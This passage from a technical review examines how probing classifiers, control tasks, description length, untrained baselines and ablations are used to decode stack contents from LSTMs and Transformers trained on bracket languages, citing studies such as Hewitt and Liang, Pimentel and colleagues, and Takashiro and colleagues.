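Even a head that learns nothing can have high per-slot accuracy, because the score counts empty slots. Suppose a language has ten bracket types, 20 stack slots and an average depth of 3. A head that always outputs ε gets 17 of the 20 slots right on average, or 85%. The table shows what a head would score if it decoded a little more of the stack and guessed the rest, assuming that all ten types are equally common and the stack is never empty.

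| What the head knows | Per-slot accuracy | Accuracy on occupied slots | Exact-stack accuracy at depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it always answers ε) | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| The depth | 86.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| The depth and the current symbol | 88.75% | 25% | 0.1% or 1% |
| The depth and the top bracket | 91% | 40% | 1% |

The current symbol helps because half the symbols in a balanced string are opening brackets, and each is on top of the stack just after the automaton reads it. The last row is roughly what a Transformer decoder needs for its next prediction. A network that stored only that information would score 91% with no information about the lower slots.

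With 20 slots, a score of 97% means an average of 0.6 wrong slots per step. If an average of three slots are occupied and all the errors fall on them, the head gets only 80% of the occupied slots right. If errors in different slots were independent, exact-stack accuracy, the share of steps with every slot right, would be $0.97^{20}$, or about 54%. It can range from 40%, if no two errors fall on the same step, to 97%, if all the errors fall on steps where every slot is wrong.

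The score from always answering ε also rises with the number of slots. With an average depth of 3, it is 40% on five slots and 92.5% on forty. Shi and colleagues plot stack accuracy for Dyck languages with m from 2 to 40, so accuracy on the occupied slots could fall as m grows even if the curve stays level.

One remedy is to score a slot only when it holds something. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) did this with linear probes fitted to the fifth layer of the language model Pythia-1B, on strings with four bracket types. From the bottom slot up, the accuracies were 79%, 61%, 57% and 50%, where guessing would give about 25%. The pooled accuracy over the four slots was 67%. It would have been 82% if empty slots at the same positions had been counted as correct.

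It is also unclear whether the SCAN scores measure per-slot or exact-stack accuracy. Shi and colleagues define stack accuracy as the average over slots for the artificial languages, but for SCAN they say only "the accuracy of the stack prediction". The instructions that shihui2010 published with the code don't define it either. The LSTM's 16.61% suggests exact-stack accuracy, since always predicting ε would probably score far higher per slot. The nine stacks in the worked parsing example are all different, so a head that always predicted one of them would be exactly right 11% of the time, which is closer to the LSTM's score.

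If the SCAN scores count only exact matches of the whole stack, they can't be compared directly with the Dyck scores. With three slots and independent errors, getting 91.30% of whole stacks right corresponds to getting about 97% of slots right, and 16.61% corresponds to about 55%. The LSTM's 75-point drop in whole-stack accuracy would then be a drop of about 42 points in per-slot accuracy.

### The string already determines the stack

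A score well above the floor may still reflect the classifier's computation more than the network's. The automaton is deterministic, so the symbols read so far determine its stack. If a hidden vector preserves those symbols, a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute the stack from them, even if the network has not.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this argument for probes in general. They measure what a vector R reveals about a label T by mutual information:

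$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. By the data-processing inequality, no function of R can carry more information about T than R does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a network gives every input its own vector, which they call a mild assumption because even vectors drawn at random from a continuous range would coincide with probability zero. Under this assumption, some function recovers the input from the vector, so the two carry the same information about T. When T is the stack, $H(T\mid R) = 0$.

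A network might only copy the six symbols of the running example into six segments of its vector. A sufficiently powerful probe could then learn to push and pop itself, and would score 100% even though the network never computed a stack.

The assumption that different inputs produce different vectors can fail. Yao and colleagues' hand-built decoder gives `( [` and `{ [` the same vector at the second position. The argument also ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. With random weights, two vectors are unlikely to be identical, but they may differ too little for any practical probe to separate them.

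A stack score thus measures how easily a particular probe, with a particular amount of training data, can extract the stack. Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, because a probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T\mid R)$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T\mid R)$$

For example, if three bracket types are equally likely on top of the stack, $H(T)$ is 1.58 bits. A probe that always gives the correct type a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.15 bits, so the vector holds at least 1.43 bits about the top bracket. A worse probe would give a smaller lower bound for the same vector, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing.

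Pimentel and colleagues predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from the vectors of BERT, a Transformer encoder, and from fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't contain less information than fastText's. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute such negative results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set, and call for a rigorous measure of how easily information can be extracted.

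*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure that counts only the information a probe can extract from a limited amount of data. This measure does not obey the data-processing inequality, so a network that arranges the stack in readable slots can provide more of this information than the original string does.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "dog" might always be labelled a verb. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

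Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe did nearly as well on random labels, which ELMo could not have learned.

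This design doesn't carry over directly to brackets. Dyck-(3,5) has six symbols, so a control that gives each symbol a random label leaves only six symbol-label pairs to memorise. Almost any probe could learn them from a vector that encodes the current symbol, so even a perfect stack probe would have a selectivity of about zero.

A control based on position would work better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two such controls. Its probes predict which hidden vectors from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into the model. Vectors from early positions work more often. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the vectors at each position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

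For Dyck, the shuffle would swap stack labels among the vectors at step 3 of many strings. The depth at step 3 is always 1 or 3, and shuffling preserves this, so a control probe could still learn which slots are usually empty at each step. Selectivity, the real probe's accuracy minus the control's, would therefore exclude most of the accuracy that comes from predicting empty slots and measure what the real probe decoded about the individual string. If the control probe scored 85%, selectivity could not exceed 15 points, so 11 points would be a good result.

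Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity rewards probes for being bad at memorising, though memorising is part of knowing a language. They also point out that a simple look-up table solves Hewitt and Liang's control task as well as anything can. Their alternative keeps the real labels and replaces the vectors with less informative ones, as in the comparison with fastText. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that changing the labels and changing the vectors are equivalent if the change is random. For a stack, it matters more which regularities the control keeps, such as the link between position and depth.

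*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. It treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may or may not have relied on spurious features.

### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort as a description length. This is the number of bits that a sender who has the vectors and their labels needs to transmit all the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors.

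In the version that is easier to compute, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way. With K possible labels and N examples, of which the first n go uncompressed, the total is:

$$L = n\log_2 K + \sum_{j=n+1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

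Here $q_j$ is the probability that the most recently trained probe gives to the correct label of example j.

Suppose the sender has 1,000 labels for the top of the stack, each one of three brackets or ε. The first 100 take 2 bits each, or 200 bits. If the top bracket is easy to decode from the vectors, a probe trained on those 100 might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 from then on, and the other 900 labels would need only 13 bits. If it is harder to decode, the probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.5 until it has seen 500 examples, and 0.99 after that. The total would be 607 bits instead of 213, even though both probes end up equally accurate.

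Voita and Titov applied the measure to ELMo and Hewitt and Liang's control task. They used a second version here, which transmits the probe's weights explicitly:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

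In layer 1, the probe's accuracy on the real and random labels differed by less than six points, but encoding the random labels took more than five times as many bits. In layer 0, which represents words without context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, yet the real labels still had the shorter code. The simpler version gave similar results, and the description length was stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy varied.

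Empty slots can distort this measure too. In the language with 20 slots and ten bracket types, a uniform code needs 3.46 bits per slot. A probe that ignores the vector and assigns a probability of 85% to ε (an empty slot) and 1.5% to each bracket type needs only 1.11 bits. The right baseline for a stack probe's code length in this language is therefore 1.11 bits per slot.

### Smaller probes

A more direct way to keep a probe from learning the task itself is to make it smaller. Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of one probe from 1,000 units to 10. Its accuracy on real part-of-speech tags barely changed, at 97.2%, while its accuracy on random tags fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity, which is the gap between these two accuracies.

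A small probe can miss information. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe scored 89.0% and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. If a stack is stored in the digits of a single number, a linear probe can't read the brackets below the top one at all.

A small probe, even a linear one, can also decode a stack depth that the network never computed. The imaginary network that copies each symbol into its own segment doesn't compute depth, but a linear probe can compute it exactly from those copies by adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing one.

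### Untrained networks

Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training the network. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained LSTM over ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its outputs got 96.3% of the parts of speech right. Probes on ELMo's own two layers scored 97.2% and 96.6%, so training added less than one point. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained layers.

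Ji and colleagues made the comparison for brackets in Pythia-1B, which has 154 public checkpoints from the start of training to the end. They fitted linear probes to the second layer to predict the depth and the distance back to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. At step 5 of the running example, after `( [ ] { }`, the depth is 1 and the distance is 4. The score is $R^2$, the share of each quantity's variation that the probe predicts, measured on new strings.

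| Quantity | Bracket types | Untrained | Training step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2 | 0.864 | – | – |
| Distance to last open bracket | 2 | 0.034 | 0.558 | 0.684 |
| Distance to last open bracket | 4 | 0.226 | 0.637 | 0.589 |

Depth was thus easy to decode before the model had learned anything, probably because an untrained attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly over the earlier symbols. Its output is then close to an average of their vectors, which reflects how many opening and closing brackets there have been. The average doesn't show which brackets have been paired, and the distance depends on that pairing.

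A high score for depth is therefore little evidence of what training adds unless the researchers also report the untrained network's score. This matters for the probes of Tiwari and colleagues and of Singh, which predict depth. Pythia's result may not fully apply to their smaller networks, because Pythia's vectors have 2,048 numbers, which give a linear probe far more values to use. The distance to the last open bracket is a better label for detecting what training adds, although with four bracket types it was also partly decodable before training.

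### Longer strings and unseen stacks

Accuracy on new strings is weak evidence if those strings contain the same stacks as the training strings. Dyck-(3,5) has only 364 stacks, and a probe could learn to recognise each one. To test for this, a researcher could remove every prefix with the stack `( { [` from the probe's training data and then test the probe on those prefixes. A probe that reads each slot separately should succeed, while one that has memorised whole stacks should fail.

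Stacks deeper than those in the training data are a harder test, but a probe with a separate output for each slot can fail it for a trivial reason. If the probe was trained only on depths up to 3, the fourth slot was always empty in training, so the probe will predict ε there however clearly the vector encodes a fourth bracket. The test is fairer for a probe that counts slots from the top or uses one shared head for all slots.

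Testing on longer strings of the same depth avoids this problem. The stack heads of Bhattamishra and colleagues passed this test on strings up to three times as long as those in training. Ji and colleagues found directions for the stack in Pythia-1B on strings of 48 symbols, and removing these directions also harmed the model's predictions on strings of 128. If the probe and the network's own predictions both fail on longer strings, the network has probably lost the stack. If only the probe fails, it may have relied on something that changes with length, or the network may hold the stack somewhere else.

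### Heads trained together with the network

In oracle training, errors in the stack predictions also change the network's weights, and this alters what each check can show.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. Joint training breaks this assumption because the whole network can learn them, and Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which whole networks fitted completely random labels. The same problem can arise even without joint training. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a language model a trained prompt, so the model's own layers help with the task. It scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the study, but another of the study's tests pointed the other way. *Probing via Prompting* therefore questions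 whether accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone.

A control for oracle training would have to retrain the whole network on different labels. For example, the five slots could hold the last five symbols of the string instead of the stack. Shi and colleagues' output heads could already produce these labels, because their stack alphabet includes the closing brackets. If an LSTM learned these labels as well as it learned the stack, its high stack score would reflect a general ability to store what it is trained to store. Shi and colleagues report no such control.

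A researcher can still get an untrained baseline by freezing the network at its random weights and training only the heads. The gap between this baseline and the score from oracle training shows how much training the network added. Repeating the test with a network trained only to predict the next symbol would show how much of the gap is due to the state and stack labels.

Limiting the size of the heads no longer prevents them from computing the stack themselves in the same way, because the network can rearrange its vector during training to suit whatever head it has. If linear heads succeed, the network can learn to make the stack linearly readable, which is a stronger result than success with the two-layer heads of Shi and colleagues. Description length also changes meaning, because computing it would require retraining the whole network on each larger block of strings. It would then measure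 how much labelled data the network and heads together need to learn the automaton.

Tests on longer strings or unseen stacks work the same way whether the network or the head has learned the labels. Shi and colleagues used the same k and m for their training and test strings, so we can't tell from their scores whether the networks could handle deeper stacks.

After oracle training, a researcher can also freeze the network and fit new probes to it. For the LSTM with latent decomposition, these probes could take both $h_t$ and $c_t$ as input. If they recovered the stack easily, the LSTM stored the stack but the original heads failed to decode it. A large probe might instead reconstruct the stack from traces of the string, so it would be fairest to compare the probe's description length on this LSTM with its description length on the one with forced decomposition.

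## Stack contents in networks trained without stack labels

Training a network to predict the next symbol doesn't reward it for storing a stack in readable form, and a Transformer decoder may not need to store one. Researchers have still recovered parts of the stack from such networks with frozen probes. They can usually recover its depth. Recovering the brackets below the top is a harder test, and few studies have tried it.

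### Early probes of recurrent networks

The method was first used on nested arithmetic, in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017). The paper trained GRUs with 15-dimensional hidden vectors to read expressions such as `(5 − ((2 − 3) + 7))` and output the result, giving them no labels for the intermediate steps.

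The researchers then described two methods a GRU might use. A recursive method works out each inner bracket separately and keeps unfinished results on a stack. A cumulative method keeps a running total, plus a stack of signs that determine whether to add or subtract the next number. After the 3 in this expression, the recursive method holds 2 − 3 = −1, while the cumulative method holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

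Hupkes and colleagues fitted a linear "diagnostic classifier" for each method, cumulative and recursive, to predict the method's intermediate values from the hidden vectors of their best GRU. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones, so the GRU probably kept no stack of results. If they had tested only the recursive method, they might have taken the 0.52 as partial evidence for such a stack.

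The cumulative method didn't fit perfectly either. The classifiers did poorly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as `(5 − (2 − (3 − 7)))`, although the cumulative method never has to recover an earlier sign in these expressions.

Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) trained the stack heads described earlier and also probed a frozen LSTM that had been trained only to predict the legal next symbols in strings with two types of bracket. A small feed-forward probe on the cell state $c_t$ recovered the depth at every step of every validation string.

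The LSTM's behaviour is better evidence about the stack's contents. The researchers trained LSTMs and Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols with at most ten brackets open, then tested them on longer strings with the same depth limit. The table gives the share of strings on which every prediction was right, averaged over the five best configurations of each network:

| Bracket types | Network | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 symbols | 102–150 symbols |
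|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | LSTM | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| 2 | Transformer | 99.9% | 92.1% | 36.3% |
| 3 | LSTM | 99.7% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| 3 | Transformer | 90.1% | 48.9% | 6.4% |
| 4 | LSTM | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| 4 | Transformer | 94.4% | 49.3% | 5.6% |

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that the Transformers failed on longer strings because those strings required positional encodings that were absent from training. When the strings became deeper instead of longer, both types of network gradually got worse, and the Transformers did somewhat better than the LSTMs.

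The researchers also used a trained LSTM to generate every string of up to ten symbols that its predictions allowed. It produced all 1,619 legal strings, including the empty string, and no illegal ones. With two bracket types, there are 63 possible stacks of up to five brackets, and each can be built and emptied within ten symbols. By the closing-suffix argument given earlier, the LSTM must have had a different pair $(h_t, c_t)$ for each stack. This conclusion doesn't require a probe, but it also doesn't show whether a linear probe could read the brackets from these pairs.

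### Depth in a one-layer Transformer

In 2025, Tiwari and colleagues extended the probing method to Transformers. They describe their study as the first, to their knowledge, to use probing classifiers on models trained on formal languages, although the LSTM probe of 2020 came earlier. They trained one-layer networks on Dyck-1, the balanced strings of a single bracket type, and on the languages Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6.

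A Shuffle-k string interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own type of bracket. The string `( [ ) ]` is legal in Shuffle-2 even though its brackets cross, because the round and square brackets balance separately. Recognising the language takes one counter per bracket type. Tiwari and colleagues treat each counter as the depth of a separate stack and fit a probe to each.

In Dyck-1, depth determines the stack's contents because the stack holds only one kind of symbol. In Shuffle-2, the strings `( [` and `[ (` give the same two depths, and the network doesn't have to store their order because either bracket may close first. A PDA can't recognise this language because it has only one stack. After `( ( [ [ [`, for example, it would have to remove the square brackets to reach the round ones underneath. The Shuffle probes therefore test for a set of counters rather than a PDA's stack.

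Tiwari and colleagues plot their accuracies and report that even linear probes did well. Singh tabulates some of the selectivities for linear probes and credits them to their study:

| Language | Stack probed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 1 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 1 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 2 | 85.8% |

These numbers depend on a weak control. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, which a probe could memorise, but Tiwari and colleagues scrambled the depth labels. According to Singh, the control probe is trained on the scrambled labels and tested on the true ones. The scrambled labels are unrelated to the hidden vectors, so the probe can't learn anything from them that helps on new strings, and its accuracy will nearly always be close to chance, however powerful it is. Selectivity is then little more than the real probe's accuracy minus chance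 accuracy.

The control seems to have done worse than a probe that ignores the vectors and always guesses the most common stack depth. Selectivity on Shuffle-6 was 85.8%, so the control's accuracy was at most 14.2%. A string of 50 symbols has only about eight brackets of each type, four of them opening, so each stack should rarely be more than four deep. That leaves five common depths, from 0 to 4, and the most common should make up about a fifth of the labels or more. Perhaps the control did so badly because its random labels were spread evenly over many depths, including rare ones.

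Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the scores in the table rise with the number of bracket types because each counter changes less often. But more bracket types also make each stack shallower, and a shallow stack's depth is easier to guess. Comparing each probe's score with the score from always guessing the most common depth in its language would help to separate the two explanations.

Predicting the next bracket also didn't require the exact depth. An opening bracket is always legal in these languages, and a closing bracket is legal whenever at least one bracket of its type is open, so the last layer only has to record whether each type's depth is zero. An attention layer could do this with the averaging step from Yao and colleagues' decoder, which gives only the depth divided by the position. Recovering the exact depth would then require multiplying by the position, which a linear probe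 can't do in general. This may partly explain the low Dyck-1 score, since depths vary most there.

To check their probes, Tiwari and colleagues built a Transformer with a known method. They wrote a program for Dyck-1 in RASP, a programming language of operations that a Transformer can perform, and compiled it into a network's weights with Tracr. The probes recovered the depth from this network too, but they might also recover it from a Transformer that doesn't compute depth, as a linear probe did with the untrained Pythia-1B. A compiled network that solves some other task on the same strings would be a useful second check.

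Tiwari and colleagues do not claim that the networks use the depth information they found. Singh later tested whether the networks use it by removing a depth direction from the hidden vectors.

### Brackets below the top of the stack

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, probed for the brackets themselves. They mainly studied a recurrent network that updates its state several times per symbol, reusing the same weights, and carries the result forward to the next symbol. They compared this looped network with an LSTM, a Transformer and Mamba2, a more recent recurrent design.

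All the networks learned Dyck-(30,5) from 10,000 strings of 10 to 40 symbols. At each step, the target was the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack, or an asterisk if the stack was empty. For the running example `( [ ] { } )`, the targets would be `) ] ) } ) *`. These targets effectively label the top slot, so it is unsurprising that a probe can decode it. The networks received no labels for the brackets underneath until those brackets came to the top.

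The researchers then froze the networks and fitted linear probes on strings of the training lengths, with a separate output for each stack slot, counted from the top. They tested the probes on strings of 2,560 symbols and plotted accuracy against each bracket's age, the number of steps since the network had read it. They left out empty slots and brackets the network had only just read, so a probe couldn't score by answering ε or copying the current symbol, and guessing would be right only one time in 30.

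The looped network kept all five brackets linearly readable. The baseline networks mostly kept only the top bracket readable or lost brackets as those brackets got older. Takashiro and colleagues plot a curve for each network but describe the baselines together, and don't say which kind of loss the LSTM or the Transformer showed.

The same probe curve would mean different things for the LSTM and the Transformer, because only the Transformer can look back at earlier positions for a bracket missing from its current vector. The paper refers only to "hidden states", so the LSTM may have kept some brackets in its cell state $c_t$, which the probe didn't read. The Transformer was tested at positions up to 64 times as far into a string as any in training, where both its retrieval of earlier brackets and the probe could fail.

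The networks' predictions help to interpret the probe results. Takashiro and colleagues tested the networks on strings that open a few brackets and then repeat a single pair, such as `[ ( ) ( ) ( )`. After each `(` the target is `)`, which depends only on the current symbol. After each `)` the target is `]`, which depends on a bracket from the start of the string. A network with no memory can get half of these targets right. The baselines' accuracy fell soon after the strings became longer than those in training. The baselines had probably lost the lower brackets, or in the Transformer's case the ability to find them, rather than stored them in a form that the probe couldn't read.

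A larger Transformer, Qwen3-4B-Base (four billion parameters), had the same problem after fine-tuning on the same short strings. It did well at the training lengths but scored only about 50% at 20,480 symbols, the same as a network with no memory. The looped network still scored about 80% at 100,000 symbols. If it got all the easy targets right, it retained the earlier bracket about 60% of the time.

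The extra updates for each symbol seem to matter more to the looped network's advantage than the type of block it repeats. The network did about as well when the repeated block was an LSTM with an added feed-forward layer as it did with blocks based on attention, so LSTM gates are not an obstacle in themselves. Size doesn't explain the advantage either, since the looped network had 1.4 million parameters, compared with 37.1 million for the LSTM and 21.3 million for the Transformer.

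Another test kept the strings at 10 to 40 symbols but allowed up to ten open brackets. The researchers kept the networks' weights fixed and refitted the probes on these deeper strings, so that every slot had a trained output. The looped network again did better than the baselines. Because the string lengths hadn't changed, unfamiliar positions can't explain the Transformer's lower accuracy, though it may still have been looking up brackets instead of storing them together.

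### Parser stacks in GPT-2

Partway through an English sentence, more than one stack can be correct. After "Even though the band left the party", "the party" could be the object of "left" or the subject of a verb still to come. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) therefore fits probes that assign probabilities to a parser's possible actions. The parser keeps a stack of partial sentence trees, each represented by its main word. It can join the top two trees in either direction or move on to the next word.

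Eisape and colleagues compared several probes on GPT-2. One received only GPT-2's vectors for the two words at the top of the parser's stack. Another had no stack and used attention to combine the vectors of all the earlier words. The probe without a stack predicted individual parser actions better but produced less accurate parses of whole sentences. They conclude that GPT-2's handling of syntax may be based on a stack.

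But the parser maintained this stack outside GPT-2. It tracked which words were on the stack and fetched their vectors from earlier positions, so no single vector had to contain more than one stack item. A decoder that stores information about each word at that word's position and looks it up later could produce the same result. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied the feed-forward version of this probe to the smaller model Pythia-70m, without the parser.

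### When the state labels are removed

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, tested whether a network would keep the state it had learned from labels during oracle training if training continued without them. The task needs a current state but no stack.

A typical problem lists rules such as "Ben passes to Max" and "Max passes to Eve", then asks which name you reach by starting at Ben and applying the rules three times. Shapiro modified the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B so that the middle 12 of its 24 layers could run repeatedly, with each loop meant to apply one rule. For most of the training, the targets included the correct name after every loop. For the last 1,000 training steps, the only target was the final answer.

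Shapiro then read the name after each loop through the model's own output layers, so no newly trained probe could have supplied the answer. The experiment had two versions, one that trained the repeated layers themselves and one that left the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights:

| | Repeated layers trained | Added weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 180.6 million | 6.0 million |
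| Correct names, on problems of one to four steps | 625 of 640 (97.7%) | 636 of 640 (99.4%) |
| Extra loops that correctly applied the rule again | 357 of 384 (93.0%) | 380 of 384 (99.0%) |
| Extra loops that repeated the answer | 1 of 384 | 0 of 384 |

When the model ran extra loops after reaching the answer, it nearly always went on to the next name in the chain, so it had learned to apply the rule once per loop rather than just produce the answer and stop.

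The total of 640 names is consistent with 64 problems at each length from one to four steps. If so, 256 of the names are final answers, which the last phase of training still rewarded, and the other 384 are intermediate names. Even if all 15 errors in the first version were in intermediate names, about 96% of those names were correct.

Some of the labels may have remained, though. A one-step problem has its final answer after the first loop, and a two-step problem after the second. If the last phase mixed problems of different lengths, final answers alone would still have trained the state after every loop. Because the same layers run each time, this would also help preserve the intermediate states of longer problems. Shapiro's main comparison is with models that don't loop, so it doesn't show whether a looped model could have learned the same steps from final answers alone.

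The learned procedure was less accurate on longer problems. A model trained on up to 12 steps solved 70.3% of problems with 18 steps, but only 10.9% with 22. Although a learned state can survive the removal of its labels, training on a different task can quickly erase the procedure. When Shapiro trained the version with added weights to follow the rules backwards, its accuracy on the original task fell within 100 training steps to 9.4% at the worst length, even though a quarter to a third of the training examples still came from that task.

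### When the state is revealed less often

Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, varied how often the training text reveals the state. Each text records a Python session in which commands such as `a, b = b, a` rearrange the values of five variables, and occasional print commands reveal part of the current arrangement. The network learns by predicting the text, including each printed value.

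Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a Transformer language model, was fine-tuned on sessions of 64 commands. When the commands swapped two values at a time, its accuracy fell quickly as the gap between reveals grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five values, the model did not learn the task.

Siems and colleagues trained a Transformer and two versions of DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, from scratch with increasingly sparse reveals. Each network had about 280 million parameters. Training started with sessions of 8 commands and a reveal after every command, and ended with sessions of 64 commands and a reveal after every eighth. Only one version of DeltaNet reliably learned to track the variables, and it still did so on sessions of 128 commands with a reveal after every sixteenth.

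Both versions of DeltaNet multiply their memory by a matrix at each step, but only the successful version allows the matrix to have negative eigenvalues, down to −1. Swapping two values is a reflection, which requires an eigenvalue of −1. The sparse reveals therefore contained enough information to learn from, but only a network that could represent swaps was able to use it.

Unlike oracle labels, printed values are both training targets and part of the text that the network reads. Making them rarer therefore removes training targets and also makes the network track the variables for longer without a reminder. The researchers could separate these effects by keeping all the printed values in the text but training the network to predict only some of them.

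The Transformers' failure on this task is also weak evidence about their ability to process brackets with bounded nesting depth. Yao and colleagues' decoder handles such brackets with two layers, but no comparable method with a fixed number of layers is known for arbitrary rearrangements of five values.

A direct test for stacks would take a network after oracle training, continue training it on next symbols alone, and then fit new probes to every slot. A Transformer decoder's $h_t$ could lose the lower brackets without the decoder making more mistakes, while an LSTM would still need to store them, perhaps in a form that is harder to decode. Shi and colleagues could have run a similar test on their networks, since their phase 1 continues after oracle training with only "legal" and "illegal" as labels. They report how well those networks recognised strings, but not whether the stack could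 still be decoded from them.

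## Whether the decoded contents affect the output

To find out whether a network uses what a probe decodes, researchers change the hidden vectors while the network is running and look for an effect on its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by removing information from BERT, the Transformer encoder mentioned earlier. For a property such as part of speech, they fitted a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on from every vector, fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did much better than guessing the most common label. BERT then had to predict words from the stripped vectors. (The word itself was visible in the input, so BERT's normal accuracy was about 94%.)

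| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

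A probe could easily decode where phrases start, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after that information was removed. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions. The last column shows how much of the harm comes from deleting directions from the vector, regardless of what they encode. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and deleting the same number at random did almost as much damage.

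### Removing, masking and swapping

Ablating a subspace means deleting one part of a vector and keeping the rest. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $P = UU^\top$ picks out the part of h that lies in it, and the ablated vector is

$$h' = h - \alpha P h$$

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component of h along the ablated directions, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. For example, if h = (2, 1) and the only ablated direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along u has length 2. Full ablation then gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along u.

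Ablation sets the value along u to 0 for every string, but 0 may itself encode information about the stack. If an empty stack normally gives values below 1 and a non-empty stack gives values above 1, ablation makes every stack look empty. Accuracy can therefore drop because ablation introduces false information, not only because it removes information.

A researcher can also cut the connection between two positions in one layer of a Transformer by setting its mask entry $M_{ij}$ to −∞, as the causal mask does for later symbols. The softmax then spreads the lost weight over the other positions. After `( [ ] { }`, masking the connection from position 5 to position 1 would stop the network from reading the `(` that it has to close next.

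An interchange replaces one part of a vector with the same part from another run:

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} - P h_{\text{base}} + P h_{\text{source}}$$

Suppose the base run has read `( [` and the source run `{ [`, and P picks out the bottom slot. After the swap, the next closing bracket should still be `]`, but the one after that should change from `)` to `}`. General damage to the network could lower accuracy, but it is unlikely to produce this specific change.

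### Two opposite results for depth

Singh and Sharma and colleagues both removed depth from Transformers trained on brackets, and got opposite results.

Singh took a linear probe for the depth of one bracket type, fitted to a one-layer network trained on the interleaved strings of Shuffle-k. A singular value decomposition of the probe's weight matrix gives the direction along which its scores change most. When Singh removed this direction from the network's final vectors, whole-sequence accuracy fell to nearly zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Results were similar for 2, 4, 6 and 8 bracket types.

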